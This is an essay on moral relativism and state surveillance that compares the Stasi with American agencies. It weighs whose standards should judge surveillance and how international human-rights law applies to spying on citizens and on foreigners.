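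The Stasi called itself the party's "shield and sword". In *Staatssicherheit*, a reader edited by Münkel (2015), the historian Helge Heidemeyer points out that this motto omits the people, the state and the constitution. From 1968, the constitution itself guaranteed the party's supremacy. *The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann, 2014) quotes a comparison in which the Stasi existed to secure one party's power, while Western services have the task of protecting citizens, or at least act as though they do. The FBI betrayed its country's professed ideals when it tried to destroy King, whereas a Stasi officer who ruined a dissident was doing what the party wanted.

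Even so, an internal critic could have appealed to East Germany's own constitution. Article 31, as printed in the official gazette (*Gesetzblatt Teil I Nr. 47*, 1974), made the secrecy of post and telephone calls inviolable. The state could restrict it only under a statute, and only if the security of the socialist state or a criminal prosecution required it. An East German commentary on the constitution, *Verfassung DDR* (1969), explained that the state could restrict this right in particular cases but could never abolish it.

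In practice, Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at the 15 main sorting offices. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, they screened all the country's letters for items that met set criteria. In a November 1989 document in the collection, the head of the mail control department admitted that its work had lacked the clear statutory basis that Article 31 required, and wrote that the work had therefore needed to be especially secret.

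The party itself had once made similar criticisms. In 1962, its department for security questions complained that the Stasi was arresting people without a judge's warrant and searching homes without a prosecutor's order. Heidemeyer writes that the party leaders wanted better relations with the population after building the Berlin Wall, but that the Stasi hardly reacted. The criticism was sound by East German standards, but it achieved little because the party gave no concrete instructions and no court or newspaper could press the point.

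Internal criticism of this kind also does not challenge the Stasi's purpose. The government could have met much of the objection by passing a statute and having officers open fewer letters. An East German law textbook, *Staatsrecht DDR* (1984), states that the constitution did not protect "counter-revolutionary" uses of the freedoms of assembly and association. A critic who accepted this could demand that the Stasi follow proper procedures when it watched the party's opponents, but could hardly demand that it stop watching them.

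Relativists sometimes say we can also judge a practice by how well it helps a society achieve its own goals. This test works quite well against the American agencies. The FBI carried out over 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, yet the authorities had prosecuted nobody since 1957 under the main laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government. The same test gives a perverse result for the Stasi. The Bundesarchiv notes that the Stasi failed to suppress discontent, so by this standard it should have been better at repression.

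Calling the Stasi's purpose wrong requires external criticism, which uses standards the institution and its society may not accept. Sloan and Warner (2016) offer an example in *The Self, the Stasi, the NSA*, arguing that people cannot develop themselves adequately without some privacy in public, which depends on norms about what others may find out. A journalist's source, for instance, relies on such norms when speaking in confidence. Sloan and Warner use this idea to assess both the Stasi and modern American surveillance, and conclude that the Stasi clearly surpassed the United States only in its repressive use of information.

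A loyal party member could reply that building socialism matters more than developing oneself. But the 1984 textbook says that postal secrecy and other personal rights exist mainly to give every citizen assurance about their private life and relationships. If Sloan and Warner are right about how surveillance damages trust, the Stasi undermined a purpose that the state's own lawyers professed. A critic can therefore sometimes turn an external objection into an internal one, although the party member may still rank that purpose below the security of socialism.

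All this assumes that the written constitution expressed East German standards. The website German History in Documents and Images distinguishes the country's first constitution from the "real constitution" under which people lived, and describes the written principles of liberty and democracy as a façade. The Stasi's screening of the mail was wrong if a society's standards are the ones it writes down, but right if they are the ones its rulers follow. The second test would also make the CIA's mail opening right, since it lasted 20 years under presidents of both parties. The secrecy of both programmes suggests that officials did not expect the public to accept them, which is a reason not to treat official practice as the standard of the whole society.

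### Which group's standards count

A relativist must also say which group supplies the standards. Suppose a clerk in an American sorting office in 1965 has to decide whether to hand letters to an agency that will open them. The clerk could use the standards of the agency, the government, the nation or the people whose letters would be opened, and these may lead to different decisions.

Many people in the intelligence agencies thought they answered to a higher law than the Constitution. One witness justified the FBI's opening of mail by appealing to "the greater good, the national security". If an agency can be judged only by its own standards, it does wrong only when it breaks rules it accepts. Nobody thinks a criminal gang should be judged this way, and it is hard to see why a security service should be.

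The government's standards are only slightly better, since the government is the party that most needs someone else to judge it. Roosevelt asked the FBI to keep the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy, and Lyndon Johnson had it check the names of his critics. If the president's standards counted, surveillance of political opponents could be right under one president and wrong under the next.

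The nation is a more natural choice, and the Church Committee mostly chose it. But people within a nation disagree about surveillance. In the surveys of facial recognition, two randomly chosen Americans had only about an even chance of agreeing about its use by government. If the majority's view decides what is right, the minority is wrong by definition, and a majority that feared civil rights campaigners could have made the investigation of the NAACP right.

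We might not always want to use the standards of the people under surveillance, even though they suffer most of the harm. The FBI also had an informant in the Ku Klux Klan, who was present at the murder of a civil rights worker and later helped convict those responsible. The Klan's members presumably thought informing on them was treachery. We do not conclude that the FBI was wrong to use an informant against them, though this one had also beaten people while the FBI was paying him.

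Bulk surveillance makes it a little easier for a relativist to choose whose standards to judge by. The call-records programme covers nearly everyone in the country, so the people under surveillance and the nation are almost the same group. When an agency watches named suspects or a minority, the two groups differ, and the relativist has to choose between them.

Choosing which group's standards count seems to be a moral judgment itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no objective map that divides the world into the groups that matter for moral truth. If "the nation's standards count" is a moral judgment, a relativist must hold that it is true only relative to some group's standards, and we must then ask why that group's standards count. Like the Confucian families in the United States, the clerk may also belong to two groups with opposite standards, such as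 a church and a nation. Handing over the letters might then be both right and wrong.

The Stasi shows how much a moral judgment can depend on whose standards are applied. Almost all its officers belonged to the Socialist Unity Party, so their agency, party and government mostly gave them the same answers about whether their work was right. An officer could find a different answer only by consulting the rest of the nation or the people under surveillance.

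One solution is to count only the standards that reasonable and well-informed members of a society would accept. This would exclude much of what people believe out of fear or ignorance. But if reasonableness and knowledge give standards their authority, it is unclear why reasonable and well-informed people from other societies should have no say. A relativist who gives them a say is close to objectivism.

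Another option is to refuse to choose between the standards. A relativist can say that handing over the letters is right relative to the agency's standards and wrong relative to the Constitution's, and that there is no further question about which is correct. This is consistent, but the clerk still has to do something with the letters. Objectivism doesn't tell the clerk what to do either, but it does imply that there is usually an answer to look for, whereas this kind of relativist can only ask which standards the clerk already cares about.

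### Acceptance that power has produced

Some relativists appeal to agreement to avoid the problem of choosing a group. On Harman's theory, for example, moral demands come from principles that people have implicitly agreed to follow. But a few members of a society may hold great power over the others when they reach their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it may be prudent for the weaker members to accept the terms, but that it isn't obvious the terms then have genuine authority over them. Similarly, a shopkeeper who agrees to pay a gang for protection does not owe the gang money just because he agreed.

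Surveillance makes this problem worse, because an agency that watches dissenters can also silence or discredit them. The FBI, for example, planted hostile stories about King in newspapers. One of its memos recommended more interviews with left-wing activists, so they would think "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox".

Bernard Williams proposed what he called the critical theory principle in the essays published as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He held that when people accept a justification of some power over them, their acceptance does not count if that power produced it by coercion. If fear of the Stasi led East Germans to tell one another that the Stasi kept them safe, their words did nothing to justify it.

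The principle does not discount everything a government teaches. All states influence what children learn, and a citizen who learned at school to value public order may still value it after careful thought. Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. Someone who learned that their trust in a security service came from stories the service had planted would probably trust it less. Censorship raises the same question. Chinese students supported the social credit system somewhat less after researchers told them about its repressive uses.

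Secret programmes are different. The Church Committee pointed out that the wartime detentions of Japanese Americans were public, so the victims knew what the government was doing and could challenge it in court. People whose letters the CIA opened did not know about it, so their silence was not even coerced acceptance.

A relativist can use Williams's principle as a rule of evidence, without treating it as a universal moral standard. If the principle were a moral standard that held only for societies that value free agreement, a dictator could reject it. But the rule of evidence does not depend on moral views. We do not trust a witness whom the defendant has threatened, and frightened citizens are similarly poor evidence of what their society really accepts. The relativist can therefore challenge a government that cites popular approval of its surveillance. This does not show that the surveillance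 is wrong, since people might have approved of it even without fear.

The collapse of East Germany gives some idea of what its people accepted once they had less to fear. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, angry citizens occupied local offices of the Stasi's successor on 4 and 5 December 1989, and the officers there did not resist violently. Two days later, the Central Round Table, a forum of the government's supporters and opponents, demanded that the government dissolve the service, and even the ruling party's speakers voted in favour. The occupiers did not represent everyone, and some of the speakers may have voted that way to protect themselves. People may also have changed their minds that autumn. Still, a relativist has some reason to think that the Stasi had violated East Germany's own standards.

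### Which relativists the charge defeats

Whether Rachels's argument succeeds depends on whose standards the relativist uses. Suppose the Stasi's purpose was right by official East German standards, though screening everyone's mail was not. Suppose also that an outsider and an East German dissident both say the purpose was wrong, and both later describe the Stasi's end as progress.

| Whose standards count | The outsider's condemnation | The dissident's condemnation | The end of the Stasi as progress |
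|---|---|---|---|
| Those the judged society follows in practice | False | False | No, by the old standards |
| The judged society's deepest standards | True only if they conflict with its official ones | True only if they conflict with its official ones | Only if it brought the society closer to them |
| Those of the society of the person judging | Can be true | False, unless the society has deeper standards that conflict with its official ones | Yes for the outsider, but not for a dissident using the old standards |
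| Those of the individual judging | Can be true | Can be true | Yes, by either person's standards |

All three of Rachels's objections succeed against the first kind of relativism, which implies that any established secret police is right as long as its society actually follows the standards that permit it. A relativist of this kind can still complain when officers break the rules, but cannot object to the rules themselves.

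The second kind works much better for the United States than for East Germany. It lets us condemn the CIA's opening of mail, and even the Stasi's, but it lets us condemn the Stasi's purpose only if we can find a deeper East German standard that forbids it. There may have been one, since people can judge a state that claims to rule for them by that claim. But whether a victim has a valid complaint should not depend on whether the oppressors once wrote down a principle that supports it.

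The objection about progress is also more serious in the East German case. The American reforms of the 1970s mostly enforced old ideals, but East Germany changed an official ideal when it deleted the party's leading role from its constitution on 1 December 1989. This was a step backwards by the old official standards. Relativists who judge by the old society's deepest standards can call it progress only if those standards already supported it.

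Rachels's objection about outsiders fails against both kinds of appraiser relativism. The objection about citizens succeeds against the kind that ties people to their own society's standards, unless the dissident can appeal to something in those standards. It largely fails against the kind that lets individuals judge by their own standards. Prinz's theory resembles this second kind, which allows the outsider, the citizen and the employee to condemn an agency that everyone around them accepts.

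On this view, however, the Stasi officer may also judge by his own standards, and his approval is then as true for him as the dissident's condemnation is for her. A version of the second objection also applies to individuals. We sometimes think that our own basic values used to be mistaken, as a former officer might think of his loyalty to the party. A relativist who appeals only to the standards a person holds can say that the officer now rejects his old values, but it is harder to say that they were already mistaken when he held them.

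### What believing in relativism does to people

Even if relativism allows people to condemn an agency, it might make them less inclined to do so. The psychological evidence on this is mixed.

Many people seem to be partly relativist about these matters. Sarkissian and colleagues found that people are less objectivist about disputes between distant cultures, so they may judge their own country's agencies more firmly than foreign ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people also treat some issues, such as robbery, as more objective than others, such as abortion. They are more likely to call an issue objective if they hold their own view strongly and think others share it. People disagree about surveillance, so many may regard it as less objective than robbery.

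Other researchers have tested whether relativism affects how people behave. In *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (2013), Rai and Holyoak found that people who read an argument for relativism were more likely to cheat for a small gain than those who read an argument for absolute moral standards. In *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2013), Young and Durwin had fundraisers ask passers-by a question before requesting a donation. People were about twice as likely to give when the question suggested that some things are right or wrong everywhere as when it suggested that morality depends on culture.

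If these effects are real and lasting, an agency might prefer not to teach its recruits relativism. But the experiments tested the effect of a short text or a single question, not of a considered belief, and the cheating they measured is very different from secretly opening letters for 20 years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimental philosophy has a comparatively high rate of successful replication, and some studies of whether people accept moral objectivism have been replicated. This record is less reassuring about experiments in which a brief message changes what people do, because psychologists have often failed to replicate results of that general kind.

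Relativism may also have better effects. Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019) found that people who accept it tend to be somewhat more tolerant, and other studies have found that people are less tolerant of disagreement about issues they regard as objective. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. One experiment suggests that wanting to punish someone makes people more inclined to think that morality is objective, so anger about a surveillance scandal may turn people into objectivists.

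It is also unclear whether more tolerance would restrain a surveillance agency. An officer who tolerated unfamiliar opinions might see less reason to open a file on a church youth group or a women's meeting, as American agencies did in the 1960s and 1970s. But an equally tolerant citizen might be slower to condemn an officer who opened such a file.

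## Judging the surveillance of other states

People have long hoped that relativism would make societies more tolerant of one another. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits expressed this hope in the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which he wrote while the United Nations was preparing a declaration of rights. He argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. He added that science had found no way to rank cultures. Because standards are relative to the culture they come from, he argued, a declaration based on European and American beliefs would not fully apply to the rest of humanity.

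His main target was colonialism. Europeans and Americans had used the belief that other peoples were backward to justify exploiting and ruling them. When a Western government denounces the security service of a former colony, people there may reasonably remember that history.

But the statement also calls for "world-wide standards of freedom and justice" based on the principle that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. If all standards are relative to a culture, so is this one, and a colonial power that believed in its civilising mission could reject it. The principle also makes it hard to criticise a society that defines freedom as obedience to a state that watches its people. Herskovits partly anticipated this problem. He suggested that where a government oppresses people, one can appeal to cultural values that lie deeper than the political system. Such internal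 criticism works only if the society has those values.

The association still calls for restraint, but it no longer bases that call on relativism. Its 1999 declaration started from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and said that anthropologists should protest when any society denies people the chance to realise their humanity. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) says that human rights are "inherent in human existence", but that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another.

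### Why tolerance does not follow from relativism

In *Interlude*, a short chapter from 1972, Bernard Williams attacks what he calls "vulgar relativism". Its supporters hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and that what is right for a society is what helps it function. They conclude that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another's values. Williams points out that this conclusion uses "wrong" in a non-relative sense, which their definition of "right" does not allow.

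The mistake is easy to miss because each step is small. Someone might say that the call-records programme is right for the defender's country, then that it is right in the defender's country, and finally that outsiders have no business objecting to it. The theory allows only the claim that not objecting is right for the outsiders' society, meaning that it helps that society function. The speaker didn't mean that, and it may be false.

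Governments sometimes use the functional part of this theory by itself, claiming that surveillance is essential to their society's survival. Williams notes that the truth of such claims depends on what counts as a society. If a society is defined as a group with certain values, it can't survive without those values, but this doesn't show whether it needs surveillance. If a society is a number of people and their descendants, the claim is factual and often false. Williams complains that some Welsh nationalists talk as though forgetting the Welsh language would kill people. Some claims between these extremes are informative, for example that abolishing a security service would cause much wider social change than anyone expects. Such a claim would matter in deciding what to do, but it would not settle the question.

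Relativists could avoid the inconsistency by making tolerance the only objective moral truth. But then they would have to explain why tolerance is objective and, say, the wrongness of blackmail is not. An absolute rule of non-interference is also implausible. Williams asks whether a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody must stand by because he is trespassing. Similarly, suppose a foreign agency breaks into a security service's computers and finds a list of dissidents whom the service plans to kill. Even if the agency had no right to break in, it may surely warn the dissidents.

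### Justifying interference to the people it affects

In his 1984 book, David Wong offers a better argument for tolerance, based on what he calls the justification principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, we should not interfere with people unless we could justify doing so to them if they were rational and well informed. Wong does not try to derive this moral principle from relativism, but he argues that it forbids more interference if relativism is true.

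Suppose the critic's country threatens sanctions unless the defender's country deletes its call records. If objectivism is true and the programme is wrong, there may be reasons against it that any rational and informed defender would accept. If relativism is true, the critic may be able to appeal only to the importance of individual freedom, which matters less than the community's safety in the defender's morality. No facts or logic would then oblige the defender to accept the sanctions, so imposing them would violate the justification principle. But if the two disagree only about how many lives the programme saves, the critic could justify interference by giving the defender the true figure.

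This argument only matters to people who accept the principle. Wong derived it from Kant, who rejected relativism, so a relativist may wonder whether there is any reason to keep it. Wong thought there might be reasons independent of Kant. In his 2023 book, he still says that an argument of this kind depends on accepting certain values. His later claim that every adequate morality must value accommodation avoids this limitation, but it draws on the universal part of his theory, not the relativist part.

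It is also unclear who must accept the justification. An officer who blackmails dissidents might reject every argument for foreign interference, while the dissidents would welcome the interference. If the principle protects the officer from foreigners, it should also protect the dissidents from the officer, because he could not justify the blackmail to them either. The principle therefore gives a state the most protection when the people it watches could accept its surveillance, so a published programme that covers everyone gets much more protection than a secret police force.

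### Judging without interfering

Even when the justification principle forbids sanctions, it allows the critic to think that the programme is wrong and to say so. A government can also protest, refuse to share intelligence or offer asylum to people who flee, all without using force.

Public accusations still need care. In an essay in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams lists surveillance of the population among the clear denials of human rights, together with torture and political censorship. But he is thinking of governments that ruled by terror, like the Argentine junta. He calls a charge of violating fundamental rights the most serious political accusation, and thinks we should not make it against every practice that liberals reject. It matters whether a government's supporters can make a decent case that its power is legitimate, and whether people accept this case only because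 of that power. By this standard, the critic can condemn the blackmail of dissidents as a violation of human rights, but should probably describe the call-records programme as a mistake.

The European Union's dealings with the United States show that the line between judging another state's surveillance and interfering in it is not always sharp. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections are not essentially equivalent to the EU's own. The EU's Court of Justice struck down agreements on transfers to the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In 2022, President Biden ordered US agencies to limit signals intelligence to what was necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for people of every nationality. In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld a new agreement, rejecting a challenge by the French member of parliament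 Philippe Latombe, who appealed.

The European judges decided only what companies could do with Europeans' data, and did not order any American agency to do anything. But American companies depend on that data, so the judgments put pressure on Washington to change its rules. A relativist can accept this kind of pressure more easily than most other kinds, because a society can protect its members' data by its own standards without claiming that those standards bind anyone else.

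### People outside the group

Many surveillance programmes cover people outside the society that runs them. Suppose the defender's government starts collecting records of calls made in the critic's country. If this should be judged by the standards of the defender's society, the critic is under surveillance but has no say in those standards. If it should be judged by the standards of the people watched, most espionage is probably wrong.

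Williams thinks relativism is useless in such cases because the line between "us" and "them" is not simply given. Two societies that have never met need no view about how to treat each other, but once they meet they must work out terms for living together, and "right for us, wrong for them" doesn't provide any. A state that stores the call records of another country's citizens has met them in this sense, even if they don't know about the surveillance.

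Harman's theory has a similar difficulty, because the defender's officials may share no agreement with foreigners. But states can make explicit agreements, so a privacy treaty might supply the missing one.

Many states' surveillance laws protect foreigners less than citizens. Milanovic (2015) notes in *Human Rights Treaties and Foreign Surveillance* that Section 702 forbids US agencies to target Americans anywhere, or anyone known to be in the United States, but lets them target foreigners abroad. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also gave their citizens and permanent residents more protection. Even critics of Section 702 often argue on behalf of Americans. Goitein (2026) objects in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government "spy on Americans". This focus may be tactical, since foreigners cannot vote for members of Congress.

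The legal scholar Orin Kerr defends the distinction between citizens and foreigners. *A Reply to David Cole on Rights of Foreigners Abroad* (Kerr 2013) argues that governments owe their legitimacy to the consent of the governed, which creates rights and obligations between a government and its citizens, as well as the people within its borders. Cole, also a legal scholar, had asked whether Americans would be satisfied to let France collect all their communications. Kerr thinks the question makes no sense, because Americans have no rights against the French government to assert or give up.

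Cole replied in Just Security's *More on the Rights of Others* that Kerr's reasoning would also allow the United States to torture foreigners, since they are not party to its social contract. The parties to a contract can also decide to protect outsiders. Torture is much worse than reading someone's messages, so Kerr could accept a few basic duties to foreigners and deny that privacy is one of them. His argument would then depend on how important privacy is, not only on who has consented to the government.

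Milanovic also finds the distinction inconsistent. American law gives constitutional protection to citizens at home and abroad, and to foreigners in the United States, even if they entered illegally. It is hard to see what all these people share that foreigners abroad lack. Kerr could say they are either members of the society or subject to its laws. But a state that reads a foreigner's messages also exercises some power over that person, though usually less than over someone it can arrest.

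This difference in power may justify some difference in treatment. A government can use its records to jail its own citizens or to win its next election, so citizens may need stricter safeguards than foreigners do. Swire, Woo and Desai argue in *The Important, Justifiable, Constrained Role of Nationality in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that the legal case for distinguishing by nationality depends on a baseline of protection for everyone. Watt, however, argues in *The Right to Privacy and the Future of Mass Surveillance* that laws on foreign surveillance discriminate unjustly by nationality. As The Nation's *Time to End the Spying Game* puts it, "we are all foreigners to someone", so people who favour weak protection for foreigners could find themselves weakly protected against surveillance by other states.

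A society's own standards may also protect foreigners. In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the fundamental rights of foreigners abroad when it monitors their communications. A German relativist who accepts the constitution can therefore criticise German spying on Brazilians without appealing to Brazilian standards.

### Standards that states have adopted

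More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966. Its Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. A surveillance programme must therefore have a legal basis, and its interference must not be arbitrary. The article does not define "arbitrary", so a programme's critics and defenders could both accept the article.

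They might also disagree about whom the covenant protects. Each party undertakes to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has traditionally held that a person must meet both conditions, which excludes foreigners abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, holds that either is enough. The committee's reading leaves open whether someone comes under a state's jurisdiction when it merely reads their messages. Scheinin (2014), in *Letter to the Editor from Former Member of the Human Rights Committee*, challenged an American commentator who thought that surveillance alone was not enough to establish jurisdiction.

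After Edward Snowden's leaks, Brazil and Germany, whose leaders had been among the NSA's reported targets, proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2013 as resolution 68/167. In it, the Assembly expressed deep concern about how surveillance, including cross-border and mass surveillance, affects human rights, and called on states to review their surveillance laws and maintain independent oversight. The resolution is not legally binding, but the Assembly also asked the UN's human rights commissioner for a report, which kept the subject on the agenda.

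According to Milanovic, the United States and its closest allies secured softer wording before they accepted the resolution. The American representative then said that the United States considered the resolution consistent with "longstanding U.S. views" of the covenant. One of those views was that the covenant does not apply abroad, so the United States could join a consensus on privacy without conceding that it owed any to the Brazilians who had prompted the resolution.

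Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is more specific. It allows a state to interfere with private life and correspondence only if the interference is lawful and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several purposes, including national security. Unlike the General Assembly, the European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments, so its judges have had to decide what Article 8 means for bulk surveillance.

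In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court divided bulk interception into four stages. An agency first collects communications, then searches them automatically with selectors such as e-mail addresses. Analysts examine some of the results, and the agency then keeps, uses or shares what they find. The court held that the interference with privacy increases at each stage, so a state needs safeguards throughout the process. At each stage, the state must assess whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, two tests that ethicists also apply to surveillance. A body independent of the government must authorise the interception at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards.

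The British law failed because a minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception. Warrant applications also did not have to state the kinds of selector analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to particular people. Britain had already replaced this law with one that required a judicial commissioner to approve warrants.

The judges did not ban bulk interception. They gave states a wide "margin of appreciation" in deciding whether national security requires it, but a narrower one in operating it. The margin is the discretion the court leaves to national authorities because they are often better placed to judge local conditions. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, objected that the judgment had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

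The margin of appreciation mainly concerns who should decide, though it can resemble relativism or Ess's idea of one norm that cultures apply differently. A judge can let a government assess the terrorist threat without thinking that its decision is right just because the government made it. The court comes closer to relativism when it allows states more room because they disagree with one another. In this case, it noted that at least seven member states officially ran bulk interception regimes. If a practice becomes more acceptable as more states adopt it, what the right protects depends partly on what governments already do.

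Two men living outside Britain, Joshua Wieder and Claudio Guarnieri, later complained to the court about British surveillance. The government argued that they were outside Britain's jurisdiction. The court rejected this in 2023 because British agencies would have intercepted and examined the men's messages in Britain, so the interference with their privacy would also have happened there. This reasoning helps foreigners whose messages pass through the country watching them, but it is less help to people whose telephones are tapped by a foreign agent in their own country.

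In 2022, the European Union and the 38 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. Under its seven principles, governments need a legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, rules for handling data, transparency, oversight and ways for people to seek redress. The declaration is not legally binding and does not cover data that agencies take directly, for example by tapping cables. It covers call records that telephone companies hand over, but leaves open whether collecting everyone's records is disproportionate.

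The OECD drew these principles from what its members' laws already had in common, which made agreement easier. An earlier proposal for common standards, in *Security and Privacy* (2011), had a similar limit. Kleinig, Mameli and colleagues addressed liberal democracies because authoritarian states did not share those democracies' commitment to autonomy and privacy. They found serious disputes even among democracies, such as the one between the United States and the European Union over access to airline passengers' records.

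### Sovereignty and "Asian values"

Some governments object to outside judgments of how they treat their own people. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian states preparing for a world conference on human rights emphasised national sovereignty and non-interference, and rejected using human rights as an instrument of political pressure. They accepted that human rights are "universal in nature", but wanted others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion.

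The declaration combines an argument about sovereignty with an argument about culture. The sovereignty argument does not depend on relativism, since it applies one principle to all states. There are good reasons for this principle, because the people who live with a policy usually know more about it than outsiders do, and powerful states may use human rights as a pretext. But these are mainly reasons against interfering, not against judging. Sovereignty also gives no general support to surveillance, since a country can complain that a foreign agency violated its sovereignty by tapping its president's telephone.

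In the 1990s, politicians such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew developed the cultural argument into a defence of "Asian values", which they said put order, family and community before individual freedom. A government that accepts this view could say that surveillance of its citizens suits their culture, and that foreign critics are simply promoting their own culture.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in the lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). About 60% of the world's population lived in Asia, and Sen doubted that so many people had any distinctive values in common. He found support for freedom in several Asian traditions. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted tolerance in the third century BC, and the emperor Akbar did so in the sixteenth century, when the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe. Asked how to serve a prince, Confucius advised telling him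 the truth even if it offended him. Sen added that Plato and Augustine put order before freedom at least as firmly as Confucius did.

Indian tradition also includes support for surveillance. The manual of government that bears the name of Kautilya, an adviser to Ashoka's grandfather, recommends spies disguised as monks and merchants. But Sen needs only to show that Asian traditions contain both tendencies, not that they favour freedom on the whole. If they contain both, a government that calls surveillance part of its culture has chosen one tendency over another, and citizens who object may be drawing on their own tradition. Asian non-governmental organisations made a similar objection in 1993, when they met in Bangkok shortly before the governments did and denied that defending human rights encroached on sovereignty.

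Sen also argues that human rights rest on our shared humanity, not on citizenship. This claim would explain why foreigners have a right to privacy, but a relativist can reject it. Sen's historical examples do not establish the claim, because they show that people in many places have valued freedom, which is compatible with relativism.

The history of rights in China also complicates the contrast between Western and Asian values. In an interview with Marshall, David Wong recalls that a nineteenth-century Chinese imperial commissioner studied a Western textbook on international law while trying to stop the opium trade. Officials took up the language of rights because powerful Western states were imposing their will on China and had to be addressed in their own terms. Chinese thinkers first attributed rights to nations, and later to individuals too. The idea reached China in a context of Western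 power, as Herskovits might have expected, but the Chinese used it to resist that power.

### What agreement among states proves

If states with very different moral frameworks all condemn arbitrary surveillance, their agreement may seem to show that such surveillance is objectively wrong. Independent witnesses who tell the same story are more credible than one witness, even if they saw the event from different places. A German who values individual dignity, a Buddhist who fears greed for power and a Confucian who wants to protect family life might similarly support each other's conclusion that arbitrary surveillance is wrong.

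The comparison works only if the states reached their views independently and mean the same thing, and neither is certain. Governments join treaties to win trade or aid, or to avoid looking bad. When several states repeat a powerful neighbour's opinion, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the neighbour's own view. States may also use the same words but mean different things. The United States and Brazil both supported a resolution on privacy in the digital age, although they disagreed about whether the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protected Brazilians from American agencies.

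A relativist can also explain sincere agreement. According to Columbia University's *Preamble section 7*, even support for human rights that is merely fashionable must have some substantive basis, namely the "moral hazard presented by the modern state". Traditional rulers were weaker, and custom limited what they could do. The contrast applies well to surveillance, since no medieval king could have kept a list of everyone's conversations. People in many cultures may want protection from the modern state because they all face the same new danger. An objectivist will say they have recognised a reason to limit the state's power, while a relativist will say their standards have converged. The agreement therefore counts against descriptive relativism, but much less against metaethical relativism.

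Broad agreements also tend to leave the hard questions open. In October 2025, more than 60 states signed a new UN convention against cybercrime in Hanoi. It requires each party to let its authorities collect data about communications in real time and, for serious crimes, intercept their content. Each party must also provide safeguards that protect human rights and include the principle of proportionality, but it does so under its own law. Two states could therefore both sign while disagreeing about whether it is proportionate to keep everyone's call records.

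Signing a treaty does not show that a government accepts its standards. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but had not ratified it when Milanovic wrote. Britain had long been a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, yet its signals intelligence agency worried in private that exposure of its mass surveillance would lead to "damaging public debate" and legal challenges. The agency evidently expected other people to take the right to privacy seriously, whatever its own officials thought of it.

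If the defender's country has accepted Article 17, even insincerely, a critic can ask whether its surveillance programme is arbitrary without first proving that individual freedom matters everywhere. This turns an external criticism into an internal one, which a relativist can make as easily as an objectivist. The government may reply that it never meant the article to cover call records or foreigners. But it made a promise to the other parties, so it cannot reasonably insist that it alone may decide what the article covers.
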